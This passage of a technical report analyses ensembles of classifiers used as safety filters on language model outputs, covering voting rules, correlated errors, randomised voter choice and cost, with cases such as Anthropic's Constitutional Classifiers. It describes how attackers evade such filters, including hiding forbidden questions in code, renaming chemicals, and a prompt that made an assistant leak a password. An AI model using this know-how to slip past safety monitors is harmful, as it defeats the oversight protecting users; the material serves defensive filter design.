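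The likely explanation is that nine of the 549 SpamAssassin tests, which report the output of its built-in text classifier, are far more informative than the rest. A member with a random 30% of the tests gets only two or three of those nine on average and must learn to use the others, whereas a bagged member always has all nine and relies on them. Biggio and colleagues therefore suggested random subspaces where a few features dominate, and bagging where the weights are already fairly even. This is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from one collection of e-mail. They found no consistent rule for how large the samples or feature subsets should be.

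SpamAssassin's developers had already reached a similar trade-off by adjusting the weights by hand, because they did not trust the learned weights to hold up against spammers. Their default weights had an evenness of 0.601, far above anything in the table, and caught 97.4% of unaltered spam by the same measure, less than most of the trained versions.

The attacker's knowledge mattered much more than the choice between one classifier and an ensemble. For logistic regression on words, an attacker with full knowledge could cut average detection to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words, whether the target was a single classifier or an ensemble. An attacker with partly scrambled knowledge of the weights needed more than 60 changes, and one with no knowledge of them needed more than 400.

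An average of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, so it takes no more computation to run than one member, but Lowd and Meek's probing methods still work on it. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, also point out that Biggio and colleagues' approach is limited to linear members. Li and Li tested neural networks that detect Android malware, training them on examples altered by simulated attackers. Combining the networks improved resistance when each was already fairly robust, but had unpredictable effects when they were weak. The ensemble relied more on moderately informative features, much as in the spam experiments, and was somewhat less accurate on unaltered files. Attacks that imitated harmless apps still evaded it.

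### Separate subsets or stronger members

Smaller subsets with less overlap make members differ more, but each member trains on less data and makes more mistakes. In a simplified example, five members always agree on some share of inputs and err independently on the rest.

| Pool | Error rate of each member | Inputs on which members act as one | Error rate of the majority vote | Inputs on which all five err |
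|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, overlapping subsets | 20% | 50% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Smaller, more separate subsets | 25% | 20% | 13.3% | 5.1% |
| Very small subsets | 30% | 20% | 19.0% | 6.2% |

The first two pools are about equally accurate, but the second has half as many inputs that fool every member. An operator who looked only at accuracy would choose the first pool and leave an attacker twice as many of these inputs to find. The third pool's members are no more independent than the second's, and they are less accurate. These numbers are invented, and an operator would need to measure the members' shared errors to get real ones. Still, the best subset size for security may well be smaller than the best size for accuracy.

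For neural networks, the evidence on accuracy favours large subsets. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell trained every network on all the data. They reasoned that neural networks usually improve with more data, and that a bagged network is trained on only 63% of the distinct examples. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also warns that a bagged ensemble may do worse than a single network trained on all the data. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), which concerns networks that predict numbers, bagging raised the typical error on all eight data sets, by 3% to 38%.

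Neural networks also differ without any resampling, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained language models that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their data. Either kind of randomness alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and data order helped more than starting weights. Breiman's classification trees lacked this randomness, which is one reason advice about bagging trees may not carry over to neural networks.

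These results all concern accuracy or prediction error on ordinary data, so they do not show that members trained on all the data fail separately under attack.

### Members that start from the same pretrained model

Most operators today would build a text classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further on their own labelled examples. If every member starts from the same model, nearly all their information about language comes from that model, and the subsets affect only the fine-tuning.

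Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much a shared start reduces the differences between members. Their measure, called spread, is the amount by which combining the members' predictions improves on the average member, and it is zero when the members always agree. They trained small models to predict text, made copies partway through, and let each copy finish with the remaining data in a different order. If the copies share a fraction *s* of their training, the share of spread lost, compared with fully independent models, is roughly

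0.857 × *s*^0.445.

Copies that share half their training lose about 63% of the spread, and copies that share 90% lose about 82%. The formula is wrong for copies that share all their training, because it gives a loss of 86% when identical copies must lose 100%. It may therefore understate the loss for a filter, where fine-tuning is usually a tiny fraction of the total training.

Many operators save money with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Pairs of LoRA members had a quarter to half the spread of copies that continued full training from the same point. Combined with the formula, this suggests that LoRA pairs have about 8% to 15% of the spread of independent models. Larger models also disagreed less. By the fitted trends, a model ten times the size has 17% to 37% less spread.

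Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to make members differ more by penalising agreement during training. The members did differ more, but they also got worse, which largely cancelled the additional gain. The researchers therefore called the penalty "pointless". However, they tested it only on predicting ordinary text, and a filter's operator might accept slightly worse members in return for fewer shared failures.

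These experiments are only indirect evidence about filters, because the models predicted the next piece of text and all the copies received the same remaining data. Fine-tuning on different labelled subsets could make members differ more. Steigerwald and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they classified text and varied the members in several ways. They fine-tuned five members from one model with eight billion parameters, each on four-fifths of the data, using a variant of LoRA. They then added members trained from the same model with a different method, and finally members from a second model. They tested each ensemble with and without 738 extra training dialogues written by a language model. Scores range from 0 to 1 and average performance over eight categories.

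| Members | Score without synthetic dialogues | Score with synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.315 | 0.307 |
| Five members, same model and method | 0.319 | 0.373 |
| Six members, same model, two methods | 0.369 | 0.391 |
| Nine members, two models, two methods | 0.378 | 0.420 |

Voting among five members trained on different subsets gained a lot with the synthetic dialogues but almost nothing without them, perhaps because the synthetic text added noise that affected each member differently and the vote averaged it out. Changing the training method helped in both cases. Members with the same model and method also agreed more (0.62 and 0.63 for the two groups from the first model, where 1 is full agreement) than the two most different groups did (0.38). The test set had only 472 remarks and the ensembles differed in size, so the exact gains are uncertain.

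Combining different pretrained models does not guarantee a large gain either. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) describes a filter for posts on Japanese X that aim to provoke anger. A majority vote of three encoders with different designs and training data was right 84.05% of the time, compared with 83.40% for the best single encoder.

The meaning of "bagging" varies between systems. *FHAC at GermEval 2021* (2021) uses the term for a toxic-comment classifier that combined fine-tuned German language models. Its members differed only in the starting weights of their final layers and in the examples the developers held out to decide when to stop training. These differences create much less variation than Breiman's method does.

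On this evidence, an operator who fine-tunes 21 copies of one model on bagged samples probably gets far fewer than 21 independent votes. Using the same effort to fine-tune three or four different base models, with a few subsets for each, seems likely to work better, although the operator then has to maintain and run several large models.

### Microsoft's malware ensemble

Microsoft went further in this direction in its antivirus service. The 2018 presentation names four sources of difference between members: features, learning algorithms, training data and optimisation settings. Some members specialised in particular file types or in business customers. These are seven of the nine members that the presenters listed:

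| What the member examined | Learning method | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Windows program files | Decision trees | 10,000+ |
| Attributes chosen by malware researchers | Decision trees | 190,000+ |
| Behaviour on the computer | Decision trees | 6 million+ |
| Fuzzy hashes (fingerprints that change little when a file changes little) | Random forest | 512+ |
| The file's activity in an emulator | Neural network | 150,000+ |
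| The file's activity when run in isolation | Neural network | 10 million+ |
| Static, behavioural and contextual features together | Linear classifier | 16 million+ |

A further set of models combined the members' outputs. During a small attack on targets in central and western Canada, two fuzzy-hash members and a cloud model scored one malicious file between 0.06 and 0.08, indicating that it was probably clean. The member built on researchers' attributes scored it 0.99, and one of the combining models scored it 0.91. A simple majority vote of those four members would have let the file through, so the different features were useful only because the combining model could give a high score when just one of the four did.

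Parikh and colleagues also added up to ten classifiers that gave random answers. Detection fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. The ensemble could therefore tolerate useless members, but this result provides little evidence about attackers who find a file that fools the good ones together.

A malware detector can inspect a file's contents and also run the file to observe its behaviour, so an attacker who disguises the contents still has to hide the behaviour. An output filter lacks this advantage because its members all read the same text. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to give some members the output alone, others the output with the prompt that produced it, and others the model's internal state during generation.

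## Setting the voting rule

In the attack on Canadian targets, the members of Microsoft's ensemble gave the malicious file the same scores however the company combined them, but the combining method determined whether the file got through. An operator with a trained pool must likewise choose how many members, and which ones, have to flag an output before the filter blocks it.

A *k*-of-*n* rule blocks an output when at least *k* of the *n* members vote to block it. The strictest version sets *k* to 1, so any one member can block, while a majority rule requires more than half. A weighted vote gives each member its own weight and blocks when the total weight of the members voting to block reaches a set threshold, so more reliable members can count for more.

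### Fifteen members with independent errors

Suppose that 15 members all vote on every output, and that each misses 20% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. Real moderators can have similar error rates. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini missed 24.9% of the harmful items and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, and gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% and flagged 9.7%.

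If the members err independently, the number of votes to block follows the binomial distribution. When each of *n* members votes to block with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *i* of them do so is

C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of *n*. Here *p* is 0.8 for a harmful output and 0.05 for a harmless one. The filter misses a harmful output when fewer than *k* members object, and raises a false alarm when *k* or more object to a harmless one:

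miss rate = Σ C(15, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(15 − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

false-alarm rate = Σ C(15, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(15 − *i*), for *i* from *k* to 15

| Votes needed to block | Misses | False alarms | Members an attacker has to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any member) | 3 in 100 billion | 54% | 15 |
| 2 | 2 in a billion | 17% | 14 |
| 3 | 6 in 100 million | 3.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 0.0012% | 0.06% | 11 |
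| 8 (majority) | 0.42% | 1 in 5 million | 8 |
| 10 | 6.1% | under 1 in a billion | 6 |
| 15 (all members) | 96% | practically none | 1 |

If any single member could block an output, more than half of the shop's ordinary customers would get the stock apology. The majority vote misses far fewer harmful outputs and blocks far fewer harmless ones than a single member does, but it isn't the best rule for these members. Lowering the threshold from eight votes to five reduces misses by a factor of about 340, and the filter still blocks only one harmless output in 1,600.

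Five votes are enough because an objection is stronger evidence than a vote to pass. A member is 16 times as likely to object to a harmful output as to a harmless one (0.8 / 0.05), but only 4.75 times as likely to pass a harmless output as a harmful one (0.95 / 0.2). A few objections can therefore outweigh more votes to pass.

An operator can choose *k* by putting a price on each kind of error. If a share *h* of outputs is harmful, the expected cost per output is

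*h* × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − *h*) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false-alarm rate).

If one output in a thousand is harmful, the best threshold is seven votes when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, six when it is a hundred times as bad, and five when it is ten thousand times as bad. The best threshold therefore depends only slightly on how much worse a miss is, which helps because nobody knows that ratio exactly.

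Blocking an output when any member flags it can still work if each member's threshold for flagging is very strict. To keep the whole filter's false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the 15 members could flag only about 0.34% of harmless outputs. That limit suits narrow tests for particular tricks, like those in Snort, better than general classifiers, which would miss much more at such a strict threshold.

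### When the members share their mistakes

Now suppose that 10% of harmful outputs are harder to catch, perhaps because they use slang that is rare in the training data. Each member misses 90% of these and about 12.2% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 20% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122), so testing each member separately would show no difference from the first example.

| Votes needed to block | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared errors |
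|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 100 billion | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2 in a billion | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 in 100 million | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.0012% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 0.42% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 10.6% |

The majority now misses about 10% of harmful outputs, almost all of them from the difficult tenth. Within that tenth, it catches only about one output in 30,000. Changing the threshold helps very little. Lowering it from eight votes to three would reduce misses from 10.0% to 8.2% but raise false alarms from almost none to 3.6%. Adding more members of the same kind would not help the majority either, because most of them would miss these outputs too.

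Even the 10% miss rate is an average over ordinary harmful outputs, and an attacker's outputs won't be a typical sample. An attacker who tries unrelated harmful outputs at random gets the first one past the majority after about ten attempts, compared with about 236 if the classifiers' errors were independent. Once the attacker works out what the successful outputs have in common, nearly every further attempt succeeds. Choosing the voting classifiers at random for each output would make little difference here, since almost any set would pass these outputs.

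The 90% figure is plausible. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which Jin and colleagues altered texts to fool one neural network and succeeded every time. The same texts also fooled two networks of different designs that the team had not targeted, 84.9% and 90.2% of the time.

False alarms can also cluster. If each member blocks 90% of a particular 1% of harmless outputs, such as questions about drug doses, and about 4.1% of the rest, it still blocks 5% of harmless outputs overall. But the false-alarm rate under majority voting rises from one in five million to about 1%. When any one member can block an output, the rate falls from 54% to 47%, because more of the false alarms fall on the same outputs.

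Asking one model many times is an extreme case of shared errors. Some guardrails write out their reasoning before they decide, and that reasoning can differ between runs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that resampling the reasoning of one such guard changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, while using about 100 times the inference compute.

### Votes, scores and weights

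A majority vote ignores how confident each member is. Many ensembles add the members' scores instead, which uses more information but lets one very confident member overrule the others. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this danger with image classifiers in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020). They attacked three models that other researchers had trained to resist small, malicious changes to an image, using full knowledge of how the models worked. The best single model classified 54.9% of the images correctly under attack. Adding the three models' scores reduced this to 51.9%, while a majority vote raised it to 57.3%.

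On images altered to fool the summed scores, two of the models were still right about 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, while the third was right only 48.8%. The attack worked because it made the third model so confident in its wrong answers that its score outweighed the other two, whereas in a vote that model would have counted only once.

Devvrit and colleagues also had to invent attacks for majority votes, because a vote changes in jumps and leaves the usual gradient-based methods no gradient to follow. One of their attacks repeatedly picks the least confident member that is still right and attacks it. They reached 59.8% by choosing the best three of seven models. The result suggests that voting helps modestly when the members are already robust, but results on photographs are a poor guide to text, where an attacker can rewrite the whole input.

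Plain voting had one of its clearest recent successes on harmful text in a competition on German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used three groups of three fine-tuned language models for each of four tasks, such as detecting calls to action and criminal defamation. The groups differed in base model or training method, and the models in a group differed only in which four-fifths of the data they trained on. A plain majority vote of the nine came first in all four tasks, ahead of the team's own versions with six and twelve voters.

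In two of those tasks, ensembles could also include specialists trained only on the rare harmful categories, which could never vote "nothing harmful". Under any-member blocking, one such specialist would block everything. In the vote, it could change the result only when the other members disagreed. The winning entry for one task included three of these specialists. Nobody in the competition was trying to evade the system.

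Weighted votes are useful when members differ in quality. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84.8% of harmless items and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. If one member's flag were enough to block an item, any pool that included this Llama model would block at least 84.8% of the harmless items.

If errors are independent, each member's ideal weight follows from its two error rates. For a member with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the weight is

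ln[(1 − *m*) / *f*] + ln[(1 − *f*) / *m*].

The first term is the evidence from an objection, and the second is the evidence from a vote to pass. Their sum is how much the total changes when the member switches its vote. Hu's figures give a weight of about 0.8 for the Llama model, 2.1 for OLMo and 3.9 for gpt-4.1-mini. But this formula also fails when members share errors, since three near-identical members would each get full weight for the same evidence.

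Chai and colleagues' system, ARHOCD, learns its weights separately for each text. It uses five detectors, which are small language models from the same broad family as BERT. Before they vote, a larger language model rewrites the incoming text several times in ways meant to preserve its meaning. Each detector scores the original and every rewrite, so nine rewrites would produce 50 scores.

A small neural network sets the weight of each score. It starts by giving less weight to rewrites on which the detectors disagree, and to detectors whose scores vary widely between rewrites of the same text. Training on texts with known labels then adjusts this weighting. The detectors and the weighting network train alternately, on separate sets of texts altered by simulated attackers, so that the network doesn't learn to rely on detectors that have merely memorised their training examples.

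Chai and colleagues tested several versions of the system on rumours posted on Twitter, with an attack that was not used in training. The attack success rate is the share of altered texts that a version misclassified.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One detector, depending on which | 23.1% to 31.8% |
| Five detectors, fixed weights | 14.8% |
| Five detectors, learned weights, no training on attacks | 16.8% |
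| Full system | 13.2% |

Most of the gain came from using five detectors instead of one. Learned weights reduced the attack success rate by a further 1.6 percentage points, which may not justify the extra complexity for a small operator. In a separate comparison that averaged the scores, rewriting alone cut the worst attack's success against BERT from 75% to 32%, and adding the other four detectors cut it to 20%.

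Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the detector, but the four attacks they tested were all published, general-purpose methods, and none was designed to survive the rewriting step. The researchers also prove that more rewrites raise a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision. The proof treats the scores of different rewrites as uncorrelated and assumes that the average score would fall on the right side of the threshold. If a detector misclassifies the meaning that all the rewrites share, adding more rewrites will repeat the error.

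### Blocking an output and asking for another

A filter on a language model can respond to a failed vote by having the model write a new answer. In their 2026 workshop paper *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol worked out how retrying affects errors and costs. A generator writes an answer, and *n* checkers, each a separate run of a language model, vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the generator starts again. A false alarm therefore leads to a retry instead of a refusal.

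Let *b* be the share of answers that are bad before any checking, and let *P*_bad and *P*_good be the chances that a bad or a good answer collects *k* approvals. These chances come from the same binomial formula as before. The share of delivered answers that are bad is

*b* × *P*_bad / [*b* × *P*_bad + (1 − *b*) × *P*_good].

If one check costs *c* times as much as writing an answer, the average cost of a delivered answer, measured in unchecked answers, is

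(1 + *n* × *c*) / [*b* × *P*_bad + (1 − *b*) × *P*_good].

Watts and Sokol tried this with six checkers on two tasks, running each task until the system had delivered 1,000 answers. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Without checking, the model gave in or otherwise erred in 62 of 100 trials. With checking, 15.6% of delivered answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost. In the second, an attack prompt got a customer-service assistant to reveal a password in 11 of 50 trials without checking. With checking, 3.2% of delivered answers revealed it, and the checkers rejected only one safe answer.

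The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formulas produce its predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. With four, they would give about 3.7% and 0.35%. The predictions would match if four were the number of rejections needed to block, so anyone copying the design should check whether the threshold counts approvals or rejections.

The researchers predicted failure rates in two ways. The simpler method assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of approval. The other gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, so it can account for bad answers that fool most checkers. For the password task, the simpler method predicts that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 41 times the cost of an unchecked answer, while the more careful one predicts about 160 times. Both extrapolate a long way from 11 leaked passwords, all produced by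 a single attack prompt.

Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially as spending rises, provided some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when there are so many possible answers. An attacker would look for a prompt that breaks it.

A cap on retries is as much a part of the voting rule as the threshold. Without a cap, if a prompt makes the model produce a bad answer every time (*b* = 1), the formula gives a failure rate of 100%, whatever *n* and *k* are, because the system retries until a bad answer gets through. At the checkers' measured approval rate for leaked passwords, six checkers with a threshold of three would pass about 8% of leaks, so one would get out after about a dozen attempts on average. If the operator stopped after three attempts and sent an apology, the chance of a leak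 would be about 22%.

### Paying for the votes

Running *n* classifiers of the same size takes about *n* times as much computation as running one. This applies to fine-tuned language models, though not to averaged linear classifiers. Steigerwald and colleagues report that one of their smaller voters needs 5 to 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. Running nine of these in parallel takes 50 to 75 gigabytes, and ensembles that include their largest model take 240 to 530. Running the voters one after another requires only enough memory for the largest, but the user waits longer.

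Running the members in sequence also lets the operator stop once the result is certain, as Watts and Sokol point out. In the 15-member example with independent errors, eight votes to pass settle a majority vote, so a harmless output usually needs only eight or nine votes. The five-vote rule requires 11 votes to pass, so it takes between 11 and 12 votes on average. A stricter filter therefore takes more computation to run on harmless traffic, in addition to blocking more of it.

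Staged screening saves much more compute. A lightweight classifier examines every output and passes only suspicious ones to the members that need more compute. If one of the 15 members screened all traffic and sent 5.5% of it to the other 14, each output would need an average of 1.8 classifier runs instead of 15.

Running the classifiers in stages gives the first one a veto over blocking. Harmful outputs that it passes never reach the others, so the whole filter misses at least as many as its first stage does. The operator therefore has to set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms there, which the second stage can correct.

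A first stage can also refer the cases it is unsure about. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere. Its error rate on the cases it kept fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Referring half of all traffic would save far less than referring a twentieth. Referral also offers little protection against an attacker who finds outputs that the guard confidently passes.

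### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters around a commercial language model come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer as it appears. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

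Either classifier could block, so the system used any-member blocking with two members, each reading different text. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

Checking an answer repeatedly as it appears has a similar effect to adding members, because one high score at any point stops the answer. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of harmless ones when it checked after every sentence with a threshold chosen for early stopping.

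A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described attacks that exploited the division between the two classifiers. Some users scattered a forbidden question through code, and the prompt classifier passed it. Others had the model refer to chemicals by harmless names, so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the question and answer together, then split the screening into stages to reduce computation.

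The final system's first stage is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes. (The paper calls this classifier a linear probe, which is unrelated to an attacker's probes.) It averages its score over successive pieces of text so that one brief spike doesn't stop a harmless answer. When the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on 0.55 times the first score plus 0.45 times the second.

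| System | Computation, relative to the original pair | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Two stages with activations and a weighted sum | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

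The first row describes a newer version of the 2025 design, so the fair comparison for refusals is 0.073% against 0.050%. This is a smaller improvement than the drop from 0.38% that the paper emphasises. The reduction in computation is much larger. In the first two-stage system, only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage accounted for 77% of the computation. Reusing activations the model had already computed meant the first stage added almost no computation, and it then escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

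The security figures are less certain. Counts of one, two and five vulnerabilities are too small to rank the last three systems, and the conditions for attackers changed between rounds. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The 2025 system has two members with different tasks, and its successor uses a second member on only about one exchange in eighteen. Neither is the kind of voting ensemble this design calls for, because neither trains many members on overlapping subsets or varies which members vote.

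Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence for combining different kinds of members. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the activation-based classifier's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned language model's scores than the scores of two such language models did with each other. Pairing the activation-based classifier with one language model also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

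## Hiding which members vote

In the ensembles described so far, every member votes on every output. An operator with a larger pool can instead let only some members vote and keep the choice secret. Then even an attacker who understands how the pool behaves can't be sure how the filter will treat a particular text.

The operator can choose the voting members once, change them on a schedule, or draw a new set for each output. These designs differ mainly in how long an attacker's discoveries stay useful. An attacker can copy a fixed set by observing its decisions, and a text that gets through once will get through every time. If the operator changes the set every night, both the copy and the successful text may stop working the next day. If the operator draws a new set for each output, a text that passed may fail on the next attempt, but a text that was blocked may also pass.

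### Guessing which rule is in force

Biggio and colleagues' 2008 paper proposing randomised ensembles begins its argument with a small example. A spammer gains 5 if a message gets through and nothing if the filter blocks it. The filter applies either a lenient rule or a strict one, each with probability one half. A small change to the message costs the spammer 3 and satisfies only the lenient rule, while a larger change costs 6 and satisfies both.

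| What the spammer does | Net gain under the lenient rule | Net gain under the strict rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the small change | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Makes the large change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A spammer who knows that the filter is using the lenient rule makes the small change and gains 2. A spammer who knows only that the two rules are equally likely does best by leaving the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it under either rule.

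Biggio and colleagues proved a general version of this. An attacker who is unsure of the rule undervalues changes that would beat it and overvalues those that would not. The attacker may therefore give up on a change that would have worked, or make one that fails.

In this example, secrecy stops the spammer only if getting through is worth between 3 and 6. At 7, under either rule, the spammer still gains 1 by making the large change, so the message always gets through and secrecy only reduces the spammer's gain. This is a weakness for filters on language models, because someone who wants one dangerous answer may find it well worth the effort of writing a longer prompt.

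Biggio and colleagues then ran an experiment on SpamAssassin with all 619 of its rules. They trained 100 linear support vector machines, each on 1,000 e-mails drawn with replacement, which gave them 100 different sets of weights for the rules. The filter used one of these sets, chosen at random with equal probability. This hides how much each rule counts, which is closely related to hiding which rules vote, since a rule with a weight of zero has no vote.

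The simulated attacker knew the filter's threshold, the score each rule gave each message, and all 100 sets of weights. It gained 5 units for getting a message through and lost one unit for each point by which it lowered a rule's score. The results come from 55,419 test e-mails.

| Filter and attacker | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights, no attack | 9.78% | 0.15% |
| Trained weights, no attack | 0.97% | 0.69% |
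| Trained weights, attacker knows which set is in use | 19.55% | 0.69% |
| Trained weights, attacker knows only the 100 candidates | 11.21% | 0.69% |

Hiding which members voted prevented about 45% of the extra misses that the attack would otherwise have caused. The filter still missed nearly 12 times as much spam as it did without an attack.

The researchers assumed, without altering any real e-mails, that the attacker could lower any rule's score by any amount, and they acknowledged that this favours the attacker. They also called the results pessimistic for the filter, because a real attacker would have to estimate the candidate weights and could not tune the changes on the test messages. However, each side moved only once and the attacker sent no probes, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed secret choice is better or worse than fresh draws. The two designs behave differently only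 when an attacker can submit something again.

The paper also reports each side's average gain, but those figures are less reliable than the miss rates because they don't fit the paper's own rules. The attacker's gain is five times the miss rate, with nothing deducted for the changes, and the filter's gain exceeds 1, the maximum for a correct decision.

### How often to use the worse classifier

The 100 sets of weights were roughly interchangeable. But an operator's options often differ in quality, and using a worse one adds ordinary errors. Vorobeychik and Li worked out the best balance between unpredictability and accuracy for two classifiers.

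Let ε₁ be the error rate of the worse classifier, ε₂ that of the better one, and Δ the share of inputs on which they disagree. The operator uses the worse classifier with probability *p*. An attacker with unlimited records of the filter's decisions can do no better than copy whichever classifier the operator uses more often, so the copy disagrees with the filter on a share Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of inputs. If β, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the operator puts on resisting copying, the operator should choose *p* to maximise

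β × Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − (1 − β) × [*p* × ε₁ + (1 − *p*) × ε₂].

Suppose the classifiers err on 10% and 6% of inputs and disagree on 8%.

| Probability of using the worse classifier | Filter's error rate | Copy's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 7% | 2% |
| 1/2 | 8% | 4% |
| 3/4 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Up to one half, every extra use of the worse classifier hampers the copier by the same amount and costs the same amount in accuracy. If the exchange is worth making at all, it is worth making all the way to one half. Beyond that, the attacker copies the worse classifier instead, and the operator loses on both counts. The best policy is therefore an even draw if

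β × Δ > (1 − β) × (ε₁ − ε₂),

and always using the better classifier if the left side is smaller. With these numbers the condition is 0.08β > 0.04(1 − β), so the operator should draw evenly if β exceeds one third. At exactly one third, every probability from 0 to one half is equally good. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, since one might expect the best probability to shift gradually towards the better classifier as its advantage grows.

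An attacker benefits from a copy only by using it to attack, so the researchers also modelled the attacks. In the targeted case, the attacker picks one classifier and finds a text that evades it. The text is certain to get through if that classifier is in use, and if the other is in use, it gets through whenever the two agree, which has probability 1 − Δ. An attacker who picks the more frequently used classifier therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Using each classifier half the time minimises this probability, whatever their error rates are.

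In the example, the even draw reduces the attacker's success rate only from 100% to 96%. The classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Δ could be at most 16%, and even then the attacker would succeed 92% of the time. More accurate classifiers can disagree less often, so they give less protection against a targeted attack, though Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using bad ones. The model may overstate the attacker's success rate, because it uses the rate of disagreement on ordinary inputs, and two classifiers may disagree more often about a text written to fool one of them. But it also understates the success rate in one respect, since an attacker who finds a text that fools both classifiers always succeeds.

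An indiscriminate attack spoils the filter's decisions on many inputs and works about equally well against either classifier. If it reverses 30% of the decisions that would have been right, the better classifier alone errs on 34.2% of inputs, and an even draw between the two errs on 35.6%. Hiding the choice of classifier doesn't hinder an attacker who doesn't need to know it, and the draw adds the worse classifier's mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li found exceptions, for instance where the better classifier is also easier to attack and an even draw leads the attacker to target the other one, but they expected these to be uncommon. They considered most spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which is aimed at a chosen victim, closer to a targeted one.

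In a test with two spam filters trained on separate sets of features, choosing between them at random with equal probability made them harder to copy. With more training data, however, the filters became more alike and the advantage faded. The protection is also limited in theory for larger numbers of classifiers. Whatever probabilities the operator sets, an attacker can efficiently make a copy whose error rate is at most about twice that of the worst classifier. If each classifier errs on 5% of inputs, the copy's error rate would be no more than about 10%.

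The even-draw rule covers only two classifiers. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) gives an algorithm for computing near-optimal random decisions in larger problems, where the operator also faces practical constraints.

### Drawing 15 voters from a pool of 45

The number of possible voting sets greatly overstates the attacker's uncertainty. An operator who draws 15 members from a pool of 45 has C(45, 15), or about 3.4 × 10¹¹, possible sets, but an attacker does not need to try them all. Two randomly drawn sets share 15 × 15 / 45 = 5 members on average, and even sets with no members in common will agree about most texts if their members learned from similar data.

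The attacker's chances depend on how the pool divides over a particular text. Suppose 27 of the 45 members would block an output. If all 45 voted, a majority vote would block it every time. With 15 voters, the filter passes it when no more than seven of the 27 are in the voting set, and the probability of that is

Σ C(27, *i*) × C(18, 15 − *i*) / C(45, 15), for *i* from 0 to 7.

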